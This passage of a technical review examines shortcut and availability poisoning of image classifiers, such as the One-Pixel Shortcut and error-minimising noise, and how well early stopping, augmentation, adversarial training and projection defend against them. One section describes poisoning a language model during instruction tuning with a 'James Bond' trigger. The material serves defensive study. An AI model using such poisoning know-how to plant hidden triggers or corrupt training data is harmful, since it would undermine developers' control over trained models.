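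| Alteration | 0% coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 92.41 | 93.12 | 92.04 | 90.72 | 83.90 | 19.93 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 92.41 | 92.15 | 91.75 | 89.29 | 84.65 | 21.86 |
| Synthetic noise | 92.41 | 93.09 | 91.50 | 90.11 | 85.19 | 13.67 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 92.41 | 82.45 | 88.26 | 89.68 | 92.02 | 21.71 |

Dang and colleagues may have printed the four middle figures in the last row in reverse order. Between 20% and 80% coverage, accuracy rises for the One-Pixel Shortcut but falls for the other alterations, and the same happens on CIFAR-100. If the figures are reversed, the correct accuracy at 80% coverage is 82.45%. The drop at full coverage is very large either way. Their figures for a modified training method on the One-Pixel Shortcut at full coverage are best ignored, because they differ from those elsewhere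 in the paper and match those for another alteration.

Zhe and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, found the same jump for seven earlier alterations. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored between 86.4% and 93.8% at 80% coverage, and between 8.2% and 21.8% at full coverage, averaged over ten runs. For all but one of the alterations, they allowed changes of up to 25 of the 255 brightness levels, about three times the usual limit, but even these had little effect when a fifth of the images were clean.

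### Why counterexamples count for so much

Suppose a network has learned to use the mark and gives the correct class a probability *p* of 0.99 on marked images. On unmarked images it performs at chance among ten classes, so *p* is 0.1. The usual classification loss is −ln *p*, which is 0.010 for a marked image and 2.303 for an unmarked one. If 20% of the images are unmarked, they contribute 0.461 to the average loss and the marked images contribute 0.008, so the unmarked images account for 98% of the loss.

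The mark cannot reduce this part of the loss, so training keeps pushing the network towards core features, no matter how well it has learned the mark. When every sample carries the mark, the average loss is only 0.010, and the network can reduce it further just by giving the mark more weight.

In the same calculation, if only 1% of the images were unmarked, they would still account for 70% of the loss. But 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set is only 500 images, and a large network can memorise those without learning much that helps it classify new images. The number of counterexamples therefore matters as well as their share of the loss.

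### Missing marks and wrong marks

The counterexamples in these experiments have no mark. A network can therefore fit the training set by relying on the mark when it is present and on the rest of the image when it is absent. High accuracy on clean images does not show that the network has stopped relying on the mark. If the counterexamples carried the wrong mark instead, relying on it would cause training errors.

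The two-feature model illustrates the difference. Let a share κ of the samples carry a decoy that matches the label, and let the others have no decoy. With squared loss, training now ends at

*c* = *m*(1 − κ)/(1 − κ*m*²) and *s* = 1 − *mc*,

where *c* and *s* are again the contributions of the core feature and the decoy. If the core feature is wrong in 10% of samples, *m* is 0.8. At 80% coverage, *c* is then 0.33 and *s* is 0.74. The model classifies 90% of samples without a decoy correctly, but it gets every sample with a wrong decoy wrong. Coverage has to fall below 55% before the core feature outweighs a wrong decoy.

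Suppose that the other 20% of the samples carry a wrong decoy, and that the two features err independently. Training then ends with *c* at 0.67 and *s* at 0.28, and the model is right on 90% of samples even when the decoy is wrong. The same number of counterexamples thus has a very different effect on reliance, although accuracy without a decoy is 90% in both cases. Measuring how much a real network relies on the mark at partial coverage would require swapping the marks on test images.

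### What a network learns from the marked images

The high accuracy at partial coverage could have two explanations. The counterexamples might lead the network to use the content of all images, including the marked ones. Or the network might learn content only from the counterexamples, which are often numerous enough to learn it from.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, provide evidence for the latter. They used a linear classifier to design faint noise that reduces a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 12.77% when every training image carries it. They then compared networks trained on a mixture of clean and altered images with networks trained on only the clean images from that mixture, repeated to keep the training set the same size.

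| Share of images altered | Clean accuracy, mixture (%) | Clean accuracy, clean part only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.33 | 90.83 |
| 50% | 89.73 | 87.69 |
| 90% | 74.81 | 68.78 |

In the last row, adding 45,000 altered images to 5,000 clean ones raises accuracy by only 6 points. Liu and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5,000 extra clean images would have raised it as much. On this account, accuracy falls steeply near full coverage because too few clean images remain, rather than because the noise becomes more effective.

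How much the altered images add depends on the alteration. At 90% coverage, clean accuracy ranged from 70.37% for error-minimising noise to 82.47% for noise built from several checkpoints of a network trained on clean data. None of the eight alterations compared was a decoy pixel.

Liu and colleagues also analyse a single step of gradient descent. Let α be the share of altered images, η the learning rate, and *L*_c and *L*_u the average losses on the clean and the altered images. A small step changes the clean loss by

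−η[(1 − α)‖∇*L*_c‖² + α ∇*L*_c · ∇*L*_u].

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients. It is positive when a step that reduces the loss on altered images also reduces it on clean ones, and negative when the step raises the clean loss. Liu and colleagues assume that the term is zero, so the altered images have no effect on the clean loss. Training then reduces the clean loss as if only the clean images were there, but with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − α. At 80% coverage, the clean loss falls at a fifth of the speed, and at full coverage it does not fall.

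To check this assumption, they trained networks on eight fully altered datasets and measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for clean images and for their altered versions. By the tenth epoch, the similarity was between −0.09 and 0.01, which fits the assumption. But it was between 0.62 and 0.73 before training, and in the first epoch it averaged at least 0.99 for five of the eight datasets.

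At full coverage, the dot product is the only term left, so training on altered images alone reduces the clean loss while the dot product is positive and raises it when the dot product is negative. Dang and colleagues found the three-epoch window using robust noise, for which the gradient similarity was 1.00 in the first epoch, 0.87 in the second and −0.19 in the third. This fits well with a rise in clean accuracy followed by a fall. For ordinary error-minimising noise, the similarity was already −0.12 in the first epoch, which suggests a much shorter window. The evidence is indirect, because gradients can also agree when a network has not yet learned to tell images apart.

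Training on altered images can still affect a network whose clean accuracy is high. Liu and colleagues shifted every pixel value of the test images by one brightness level, in the direction that most increases the loss. This reduced the accuracy of the network trained with 50% altered images from 89.73% to 45.33%. The accuracy of the network trained on the clean half alone fell less, from 87.69% to 59.69%. Liu and colleagues interpret the extra sensitivity as a sign that the noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear model.

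Researchers can also design an alteration that harms a network despite the clean images. Zhe and Sakuma adjust theirs so that training on the mixture moves the weights towards those of a network trained with wrong labels on the images to be altered. The dot product is then presumably negative. At 80% coverage, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60.2% with changes of up to 25 brightness levels, but stayed at 90.9% with the usual limit of 8. A decoy pixel isn't designed this way, so we can probably learn little about it from this exception.

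### Coverage within a class

The share of the whole dataset that carries a mark can be misleading, because a mark on only 10% of samples may cover every sample of one class in ten. When Liu and colleagues altered only one class, accuracy fell mainly on that class and stayed largely stable on the others. Similarly, when Malhotra and colleagues marked three classes, the network relied on the pixel only for those three.

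Unmarked images, then, protect the class they belong to. At 80% coverage, about a fifth of each class is unmarked, or 1,000 images per class in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class at the same coverage, and error-minimising noise does more damage there. Dang and colleagues report 56.38% clean accuracy at 80% coverage, compared with 70.77% after clean training.

Random cropping can accidentally create counterexamples. The usual procedure for CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32 by 32 window, which can remove a pixel near the edge. Only 576 of the 1,024 pixel positions stay inside the window in every crop. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues' randomly placed pixels did much less damage than the ones they chose by search, and why the result varied so much between runs. Images from a class whose pixel lay near an edge would sometimes have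 appeared without it, even though every stored image was marked.

### Features in only a few samples

At the other extreme, a network can learn a feature that almost no training sample carries. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, adding it to just one to three of at least 50,000 training images clearly raised this count.

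Smaller patterns had less effect. Across seven patterns, the average effect on CIFAR-10 networks had a correlation of 0.98 with the size of the change, which ranged from 0.84 to 23.20 in Euclidean norm. The One-Pixel Shortcut, at 1.07, is near the bottom of this range, so a rare decoy pixel would probably have to appear in more than three images for a network to learn it.

Clean accuracy hardly changed in these experiments, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. Almost every training image lacked the mark and was in that sense a counterexample, but none had the mark with another label. The networks could therefore use the content of ordinary images and still respond to the mark when it appeared, as the two-feature model suggests.

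Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri tested networks after training, so their results do not show when the networks learned the pattern. In the two-feature model, the decoy's contribution initially grows at a rate of κ*a*², where *a* is the decoy's size. Its contribution therefore grows a thousand times more slowly at first if the decoy is in one sample out of a thousand than if it is in every sample, while the core feature's contribution starts growing at its usual rate.

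Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, observed a delay of this kind. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with about 500 samples from each. Among these they planted 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled "positive". After ten epochs, the model classified 92.8% of negative test texts containing the name as positive. After two epochs, it did so for 21.4%, and validation accuracy was 4.5 points lower than after ten.

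Wan and colleagues explain that the planted texts are outliers, which take longer to learn than ordinary samples. But these texts were also mislabelled, so everything the model learned about sentiment counted against the planted label. The experiment does not separate the effect of rarity from that of the wrong labels.

### Why these results do not carry over to full coverage

Neither reason for a delay applies when every training sample carries the decoy. Each sample pushes the network towards the decoy from the first step, and the decoy never contradicts the content. A network may still learn a faint decoy late, but experiments with rare features do not show whether it will. Evidence that early stopping helps against rare features therefore does not show that it helps against a decoy pixel in every image.

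Even in the language-model experiment, the standard early-stopping rule would not have chosen the second epoch, because validation accuracy was higher after ten epochs. Stopping at the second would have had to be a deliberate choice, and Wan and colleagues point out that a developer who does not know about the planted texts would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection that may not be needed.

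When only some training samples carry the decoy, early stopping often has little accuracy to recover. Liu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs without early stopping, and clean accuracy was still about 80% or more with 80% of the images altered. The large accuracy losses that might make early stopping worthwhile occur mainly when all or nearly all samples carry the decoy.

Methods that look for minority samples fail at full coverage for a simpler reason, which is that no training sample lacks the decoy. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training samples that the first one misclassified. If most waterbirds in the training photographs are on water, the misclassified images will include many of the waterbirds on land, and the extra weight helps the second network learn to recognise the bird.

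When every image carries the decoy, there are no such exceptions. If the first network already relies on the decoy, it classifies nearly all training images correctly, so the list of errors is almost empty. If it does not yet rely on the decoy, the list consists of images whose content is hard to recognise. Giving these images extra weight could even increase the second network's reliance on the decoy, because the decoy is most useful when the content is hard to recognise.

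Other ways of weighting the training images have the same limitation. They might change how fast the network learns each feature, but they cannot turn any image into a counterexample.

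## What early stopping on clean validation data recovers

Held-out clean images can show which checkpoint classifies clean images best, but they aren't counterexamples to the spurious feature, because the network never trains on them. How much early stopping helps depends on the gap between peak and final accuracy on clean images.

### Peak and final accuracy for 25 alterations

In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues measured both numbers for 25 ways of altering every CIFAR-10 training image. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version for 100 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 50. The last column of the table shows how much of the lost accuracy the peak recovers, taking 94% as the accuracy from clean training.

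| Alteration of every training image | Peak (%) | Final (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 66.58 | 11.64 | 67 |
| 250-step adversarial noise | 57.30 | 8.15 | 57 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 33.22 | 19.19 | 19 |
| Four coloured regions | 24.51 | 11.45 | 16 |
| One coloured region | 75.83 | 74.79 | 5 |

Across all 25 alterations, peak accuracy exceeds final accuracy by a median of 14 points, though in seven cases the difference is about one point or less. The highest peak is 87.09%, for a recolouring that did little harm even without early stopping (86.93% final accuracy). Early stopping therefore never restored the accuracy of clean training, even at the best epoch.

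Final accuracy is a poor guide to what early stopping can recover. Random noise and the four coloured regions leave the network at almost the same final accuracy, but their peak accuracies are 42 percentage points apart. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore recommend judging alterations by peak accuracy, but some later work does not. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* reports a single clean accuracy for each of eight methods on CIFAR-10, between 11.83% and 18.47%. Methods with accuracies in this range could have peaked at 25% or at 65%.

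Two rows of the table are weaker evidence about decoys than they seem. In the version with one region, every image of a class gets the same uniform colour shift, which raises or lowers each of red, green and blue by 8 brightness levels. There are only eight such shifts for ten classes, so some classes must share one, and the network needs the image content to tell those classes apart.

The other is adversarial noise, which adds patterns that networks associate with a different class. A network trained on it may learn that dog-like patterns mean "cat", which would explain a final accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy peaked at 57.30% at epoch 8, before the network had fully learned these false associations. This result is only weak evidence about decoy pixels, because they don't contain patterns associated with another class.

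### Learning speed and the height of the peak

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how fast a network learns an alteration by recording the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5, a threshold they chose arbitrarily. At that loss, the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.61 on a typical image. The loss crossed the threshold by epoch 10 for nearly 85% of the alterations, and peak accuracy tended to be lower when this happened sooner.

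This is expected if the training loss drives the network to learn content. If a mark brings the loss down within an epoch or two, the network has little time to learn anything else. Early stopping is most needed against the shortcuts that are easiest to learn, and it then helps least with those.

However, part of the relation is almost guaranteed. A network that barely uses a mark can lower its loss only by learning the content, which takes longer, and such a network does well on clean images. The harmless recolourings are marks of this kind, so they strengthen the overall trend but provide no evidence about shortcuts that ruin a network.

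The coloured regions make a cleaner comparison because only the pattern differs between versions, from one uniform block to 1,024 separately coloured pixels (the random noise of the first table). In each version, every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, so the overall size of the change is constant.

| Number of regions | Peak (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 2 | 34.96 | 31.14 |
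| 4 | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 | 24.54 | 20.32 |
| 64 | 33.21 | 13.00 |
| 128 | 44.26 | 12.22 |
| 1,024 | 66.58 | 11.64 |

Every version with four or more regions ruins the final network, but the peak rises from about 25% to 67% as the pattern gets finer. A convolutional network can detect a broad patch of colour with very simple filters, but must match a fine random pattern in much more detail. The size of a mark is evidently a poor guide to how much early stopping can recover. A single bright pixel is small but simple to detect, which suggests a low peak.

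*Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (2024) describes a similar case in networks that recognise objects from points on their surfaces rather than from photographs. Training and validation accuracy on the altered data approached 100% within the first epochs, and the alteration was highly resistant to early stopping.

### Repeated runs

The figures for the 25 alterations do not show how much the peak varies from run to run. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) gives averages and standard deviations over five runs of a ResNet-18, trained for 120 epochs with the same initial learning rate of 0.1. Training on clean data gave an average accuracy of 94.50%.

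| Alteration of every training image | Peak (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise | 67.13 ± 2.03 | 7.86 ± 0.90 |
| Autoregressive noise | 38.78 ± 8.65 | 12.09 ± 1.12 |
| Neural tangent noise | 31.71 ± 3.97 | 11.49 ± 0.69 |
| Error-minimising noise | 27.23 ± 1.83 | 24.85 ± 0.71 |
| Noise from an autoencoder | 23.99 ± 6.22 | 15.75 ± 0.82 |
| Small colour blocks | 22.72 ± 0.83 | 10.82 ± 0.22 |
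| Robust error-minimising noise | 21.90 ± 0.57 | 20.50 ± 1.16 |

The ranking is broadly the same as before, with adversarial noise leaving a high peak and simple colour patterns a low one. But the peak for adversarial noise is 10 points higher than in the single run of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, despite similar training settings, so differences of a few points between published peaks mean little.

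For autoregressive noise, peak accuracy varies far more between runs than final accuracy does. Someone with clean validation images can therefore easily improve accuracy by training several networks and keeping the best checkpoint from all the runs. If the peaks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8.65 points, the best of five runs will on average be about 10 points above the mean.

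The last row is harder to explain. Its peak is only 1.4 points above the final accuracy, even though Dang and colleagues found their three-epoch window with this kind of noise. Both experiments used a ResNet-18 and started at a learning rate of 0.1, so the window must depend on some smaller difference in the training or the noise.

### The missing figure for the One-Pixel Shortcut

None of these measurements includes the One-Pixel Shortcut, but its last-layer result gives a rough upper limit on the accuracy that early stopping could recover. A new output layer fitted to clean images should usually use a checkpoint's features at least as well as the checkpoint's own output layer does. Nine of the alterations that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested with last-layer retraining also have a published peak accuracy at the same starting learning rate. In all nine, the peak is between 0.2 and 25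 points lower than the best last-layer accuracy.

For the One-Pixel Shortcut, the best last-layer accuracy was 47.70% and the final clean accuracy was 15.35%. At this learning rate, peak clean accuracy is therefore probably between 15% and 48%. Four coloured regions had nearly the same last-layer accuracy, 48.09%, and their clean accuracy peaked at 24.51%. If the single pixel behaves similarly, early stopping would add about 10 points, and the network would still misclassify about three in four images.

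Early stopping can recover more accuracy when the decoy pixels are less conspicuous. With Wu and colleagues' randomly chosen pixels, final accuracy averaged 50.67%, so peak accuracy averaged at least that much.

### Smaller learning rates

In an appendix to their work on detecting unlearnable datasets, Zhu and colleagues looked for the highest clean accuracy that a network trained on altered images could reach. They trained each network with four starting learning rates, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and recorded the best accuracy at any point in the four runs. The table compares their ResNet-18 results with the peaks at a rate of 0.1 from the two sets of experiments above.

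| Alteration of every training image | Peak at rate 0.1 (%) | Best of four rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 66.58 | 79.30 |
| Autoregressive noise | 38.78 | 65.70 |
| Adversarial noise | 57.30 or 67.13 | 62.03 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 33.22 | 49.03 |
| Neural tangent noise | 31.71 | 45.01 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 21.90 | 41.53 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 33.77 | 40.80 |
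| Sixteen coloured regions | 24.54 | 35.81 |
| Four coloured regions | 24.51 | 32.06 |

For every alteration except adversarial noise, peak accuracy is clearly higher when the learning rate can vary. These are separate experiments, so other training details may account for some of the difference. The coloured regions remain the hardest to overcome, and even with the best of four learning rates the network stays far below 94%.

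One explanation is that a smaller learning rate only slows training down. In the two-feature model, progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so dividing the rate by ten would stretch the window over ten times as many epochs. The peak would be easier to catch but no higher.

That explanation cannot be complete. By this measure, 100 epochs at a rate of 0.0001 equal only a tenth of an epoch at 0.1. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that at the smallest rate, training accuracy on altered images reached 100%, and clean accuracy peaked much higher than it did at 0.01. Large steps must therefore change what the network learns as well as how quickly.

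A smaller learning rate can help only up to a point. At 0.0001, the network learned the content of clean images too slowly for training to converge. So a rate low enough to delay reliance on the mark can also prevent the network from learning much about the images.

The benefit of early stopping also depends on the network. A DenseNet-121 trained on random noise at the usual rate ended at 80.63%, only 0.15 points below its best. A vision transformer trained on class-wise error-minimising noise ended at 26.22% after reaching 63.42%. On CIFAR-100, a large WideResNet trained on random noise ended at 2.42% after reaching 39.19%, while a ResNet-18 ended at 53.59%, within two points of its best.

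### Windows shorter than an epoch

With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, testing once per epoch means testing every 391 steps. Suppose clean accuracy climbs to 40% in the first 150 steps and falls back to 20% by step 391. The first test shows 20% and later ones show less, so the tests miss the earlier network that reached 40%.

A high learning rate makes this more likely because the network changes a lot within one epoch. A three-epoch window like the one Dang and colleagues found gives three chances to save a useful checkpoint, but there may be none if the mark is easier to learn.

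More frequent tests add little compute. Testing on 500 images every 50 steps adds 500 forward passes for every 6,400 training images. Each training image takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, because training also requires computing gradients, so the tests add about 3% to the total. They are needed only in the first few epochs, before training accuracy on the marked images approaches 100%.

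The published peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters picked the best epoch by its score on the test images. This error is small, since the standard error with 10,000 test images is about half a point. But if they tested only at the end of each epoch, as is usual, the true peaks may be considerably higher for marks that a network learns within the first epoch. This could exaggerate the link between fast learning and low peaks.

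### The number of clean images

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping a passive defence. Someone who suspects nothing will still keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, which requires no new code or data. But this works only if they have clean validation images, so it matters how many they need.

If a network has accuracy *p*, its measured accuracy on *n* random images has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an accuracy of 57%, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points with 100 images, 2.2 with 500 and 1.6 with 1,000.

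Even 20 clean images would almost always be enough to avoid choosing the final network when it is much worse than an earlier one. With adversarial noise, the ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 57% at epoch 8 and 8% at the end. On 20 images, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so the 49-point gap is nearly four standard errors. Accuracy on those images would also show that something is wrong with the training data, since the final network scores close to 100% on marked images.

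A low peak in accuracy is harder to find. For the four coloured regions, accuracies of 24.5% and 11.5% are about 2.4 standard errors apart with 100 validation images and more than five with 500. Early stopping compares up to 100 checkpoints, so using only 100 images leaves some risk of selecting a poor one by chance.

Finding the exact peak takes many more images. Suppose two neighbouring checkpoints have accuracies of 57% and 54%, and that on a quarter of all images one is right and the other is wrong. If both are tested on the same images, it takes about 1,100 images for the difference to reach two standard errors. But choosing the wrong checkpoint lowers accuracy by only three points, so a few hundred images are usually enough.

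Results from training with wrong labels also suggest that little accuracy is lost by using validation data to choose the stopping epoch. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons and chose the epoch using 1,000 noisily labeled validation samples. Test accuracy at that epoch was 0.8 points lower than at the best epoch. What early stopping can recover from a decoy is therefore limited mainly by the peak accuracy the network reaches during training, at least with several hundred clean images and frequent tests.

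A network that scores well on clean images may still rely on the mark when it is present, as is also true when only some training images carry the mark. If new images might carry misleading marks, the validation images should carry random ones, so that a checkpoint that relies on the mark scores badly. This requires knowing what the mark looks like.

### Other uses for the same images

Someone with 5,000 clean images can use them to fit a new output layer, for example, as well as to choose an epoch. The table compares the peak accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1 with the best accuracy from a refitted output layer, for the same kind of alteration and with a ResNet-18 in both cases.

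| Alteration of every training image | Early stopping (%) | New output layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise random noise | 66.58 | 66.79 |
| Adversarial noise | 57.30 | 69.99 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 33.22 | 34.09 |
| Four coloured regions | 24.51 | 48.09 |
| Small colour blocks | 22.72 | 43.31 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | not measured | 47.70 |

The new layer roughly doubles accuracy for the two colour patterns but barely raises it for random or class-wise error-minimising noise. The accuracies in both columns are somewhat inflated because the experimenters used test images to choose the best checkpoint.

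The other option is to train a new network on only the clean images, which gave Liu and colleagues 68.78% with 5,000 images. This beats early stopping in every row of the table, and it beats a new output layer in every row except adversarial noise, where the two are about equal. In their comparison, training on the clean and altered images together did even better.

Choosing a stopping epoch is usually the least productive way to use 5,000 clean images. The exceptions are alterations, such as random noise, that still let accuracy peak at nearly 80% with a suitable learning rate. With more clean images, the altered ones hardly matter. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), training on 25,000 clean images alone gave 91.16% accuracy, compared with 95.12% for all 50,000 clean images and 28.12% for a fully altered training set.

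Early stopping makes more sense with a hundred or a few hundred clean images. It only has to pick one checkpoint out of a hundred, whereas a new output layer for a ResNet-18 has 5,130 parameters to fit and a whole network has about 11 million. A network trained from scratch on ten images per class would learn very little. It is unclear how well a new output layer would do with so few images, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used 5,000 in all their last-layer experiments.

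A set of 5,000 clean images can also be split, for instance with 4,500 used to fit new output layers and 500 to choose between checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint matters most for random and autoregressive noise, where the features deteriorate after the first epochs.

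## Whether changing the training works better than shortening it

Early stopping picks one checkpoint from an unchanged training run. Other remedies change the run by altering the images, the learning rates or the starting weights. Most of them need few or no clean images, and several recover far more accuracy against the One-Pixel Shortcut than the 15% to 48% that early stopping could probably reach.

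### Hiding or moving the pixel

Data augmentation randomly changes the training images, in a new way each time an image is used. Besides the usual crops and flips, Wu and colleagues tried three stronger kinds with a ResNet-18. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square. RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen changes, such as rotations, shifts and colour changes. The table also includes adversarial training and, for comparison, the faint error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues.

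| Training method | Clean images (%) | One-Pixel Shortcut (%) | Error-minimising noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| Mixup | 94.75 | 33.13 | 38.18 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 |
| RandAugment with Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 |
| Adversarial training | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 |

Cutout works against the decoy pixel by creating training images that lack it. The usual square for CIFAR-10 is 16 by 16, a quarter of the image's area, so it hides a pixel near the centre about a quarter of the time and one in a corner about 6% of the time. Over 200 epochs, the network sees each image about 12 to 50 times without the pixel, and can then use only the content. Faint noise, by contrast, covers the whole image, so at least three quarters of it stays visible wherever the square falls.

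Still, 61.68% is well below what a ResNet-18 reaches when a fifth of the stored images have no mark. One possible reason is that the square is itself a clue to the class. If no mark is visible, the image must belong to a class whose pixel lies under the square, which rules out most of the ten classes.

RandAugment does better, probably because it moves the pixel as well as recolouring it. Wu and colleagues found that a decoy loses most of its effect when its position varies from image to image. Mixup neither moves nor recolours the pixel. An image that is 70% dog and 30% cat contains both classes' pixels in the same proportions, so the pixels still predict the blended label.

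Augmentation works well only when the mark is small. When Wu and colleagues increased the mark from one pixel per class to two and then four, accuracy fell from 71.18% to 46.45% and then 33.51% with RandAugment, and from 61.68% to 39.99% and then 20.15% with Cutout. Cutout masks a single square, which seldom hides several scattered pixels at once.

As at partial coverage, high accuracy on images without a mark does not rule out that the network still follows a misleading one.

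### Adversarial training and the size of the mark

Wu and colleagues' adversarial training lets every pixel value shift by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Error-minimising noise has the same limit, so the shifts can cancel it, and the network becomes as accurate as one trained adversarially on clean images. The One-Pixel Shortcut's largest change to a pixel value averages about 173 levels, according to Kim and Sandoval-Segura's measurements, so a shift of 8 levels barely affects it.

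Adversarial training may even increase reliance on the pixel. It discourages the network from using features that small changes to pixel values can reverse, which include much of an image's content but not a strongly coloured dot. When Wu and colleagues added adversarial training to RandAugment, accuracy on the one-pixel data fell from 71.18% to 44.86%. When they added it to Cutout, accuracy fell from 61.68% to 24.60%. On clean data, the same additions lowered accuracy by only about 10 points.

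If adversarial training failed because the shifts were too small, it should work once they are large enough to undo the decoy pixel. Wu and colleagues tested this by limiting the Euclidean norm of the whole shift, which allows the entire change to fall on one pixel.

| Limit on the shift | Clean images (%) | One-Pixel Shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.68 | 43.26 |
| 1 | 82.58 | 50.29 |
| 2 | 73.45 | 73.70 |

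The pixel changes an image by an average norm of 1.07. A limit of 2 is enough to reverse that change in most images, and the pixel then does no harm. But at that limit the method lowers accuracy on clean data by 20 points, and RandAugment with Cutout gives a better result without that loss.

Augmentation and adversarial training each work against one kind of mark, so a dataset owner can combine the marks. Wu and colleagues put the pixel and the faint noise in the same images, and the best of their nine training methods, adversarial training with RandAugment, reached 46.23% accuracy.

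### Staged training

Dang and colleagues' staged training is closer to early stopping. It tries to detect the end of the three-epoch window, goes back one epoch, and continues training with the early layers slowed down.

To detect the takeover, it uses 1,000 training images, all of them marked. After each epoch, it takes their features from just before the output layer and reduces them to points on a two-dimensional map. A network that relies on a mark gives all images of a class nearly the same features, so the classes form tight, well-separated clusters. The clustering measure is the average, over all pairs of classes *i* and *j*, of

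*d_ij* / (*r_i* *s_i* + *r_j* *s_j*),

where *d_ij* is the shortest distance between a point in one class and a point in the other, *s_i* is the average distance from the points of class *i* to their centre, and *r_i* is the largest such distance. Dang and colleagues treat a value above 0.00026 as a sign of the takeover. This threshold is tied to the scale of the map, since doubling all distances would halve the measure.

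When the measure exceeds the threshold, the method reloads the previous epoch's checkpoint and multiplies the learning rate of layer *i* by

1 − 1/(1 + e^(*i*/(βτ) − *l*)),

where *l* is the number of layers, τ counts the detections so far, and β is a setting. On CIFAR-10, Dang and colleagues use β = 0.5. Their algorithm, as written, then permits only one rollback, after which τ stays at 1. In a network with 20 layers, the fifth layer has practically stopped learning from then on, the tenth learns at half speed, and the fifteenth is unaffected. The method thus amounts to stopping the first half of the network early and letting the second half train to the end.

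Dang and colleagues combined this with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale. In another version, they then fine-tuned all layers with the same colour augmentation. The table gives clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 and the average for six networks.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean data (%) | ResNet-18, One-Pixel Shortcut (%) | Six networks, clean data (%) | Six networks, One-Pixel Shortcut (%) |
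|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.41 | 21.71 | 93.20 | 22.42 |
| Staged | 82.43 | 53.25 | 78.55 | 54.19 |
| Staged, with colour augmentation | 86.62 | 75.58 | 82.30 | 70.94 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 93.79 | 76.19 | 93.25 | 67.68 |

Staged training alone more than doubles accuracy on the one-pixel data, to 53.25%, which is probably higher than any checkpoint from an ordinary run would reach. Stopping only part of the network evidently lets the rest learn more from the images.

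Accuracy on clean data drops considerably, from 95.04% to 59.02% for a DenseNet-121. The likely cause is false alarms, because a network that learns clean images well also separates the classes into clusters. Fine-tuning all layers at the end removes this drop on average, but it also means the early layers can learn the pixel. On the one-pixel data, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 58.06% to 45.13% for the DenseNet-121 and from 65.45% to 57.16% for a VGG-16.

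Dang and colleagues don't report colour augmentation alone on the one-pixel data, so it is hard to tell how much of the 75.58% comes from staging and how much from the colour changes. They do report 69.75% for UEraser, which uses only augmentation, and 75.59% for LE, which cleans the images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Wu and colleagues' 71.18% with RandAugment is also close to the staged result. Staging therefore seems to add little to good augmentation against a single pixel.

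Staged training has a clearer advantage for noise that augmentation does not remove. On images with robust error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 reached 82.11% with staged training, compared with 27.45% with RandAugment and 21.66% with Cutout.

The detector itself needs no clean images, but Dang and colleagues found that 20 were enough to choose β and the threshold. Early stopping can also work with that few when the peak is high, so staged training may often be the better use of a very small clean set.

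### Projecting the mark out of the images

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues remove the mark before training begins. Their method, orthogonal projection, relies on the fact that a linear classifier can find a simple mark almost at once:

1. Train a linear classifier on the marked images for 20 epochs. For CIFAR-10, it learns ten weight patterns, one per class, each with 3,072 numbers.
2. Compute a matrix *Q* whose ten columns are at right angles, have length 1 and span the same directions as the weight patterns.
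3. Replace every image *x*, written as a list of 3,072 numbers, with *x* − *QQ*ᵀ*x*. This removes whatever part of the image lies along those ten directions.
4. Train the actual network on the result.

On the one-pixel data, each learned pattern is essentially one bright dot at the position of its class's pixel. The projection therefore removes the telltale colour at all ten positions from every image and leaves nearly everything else unchanged.

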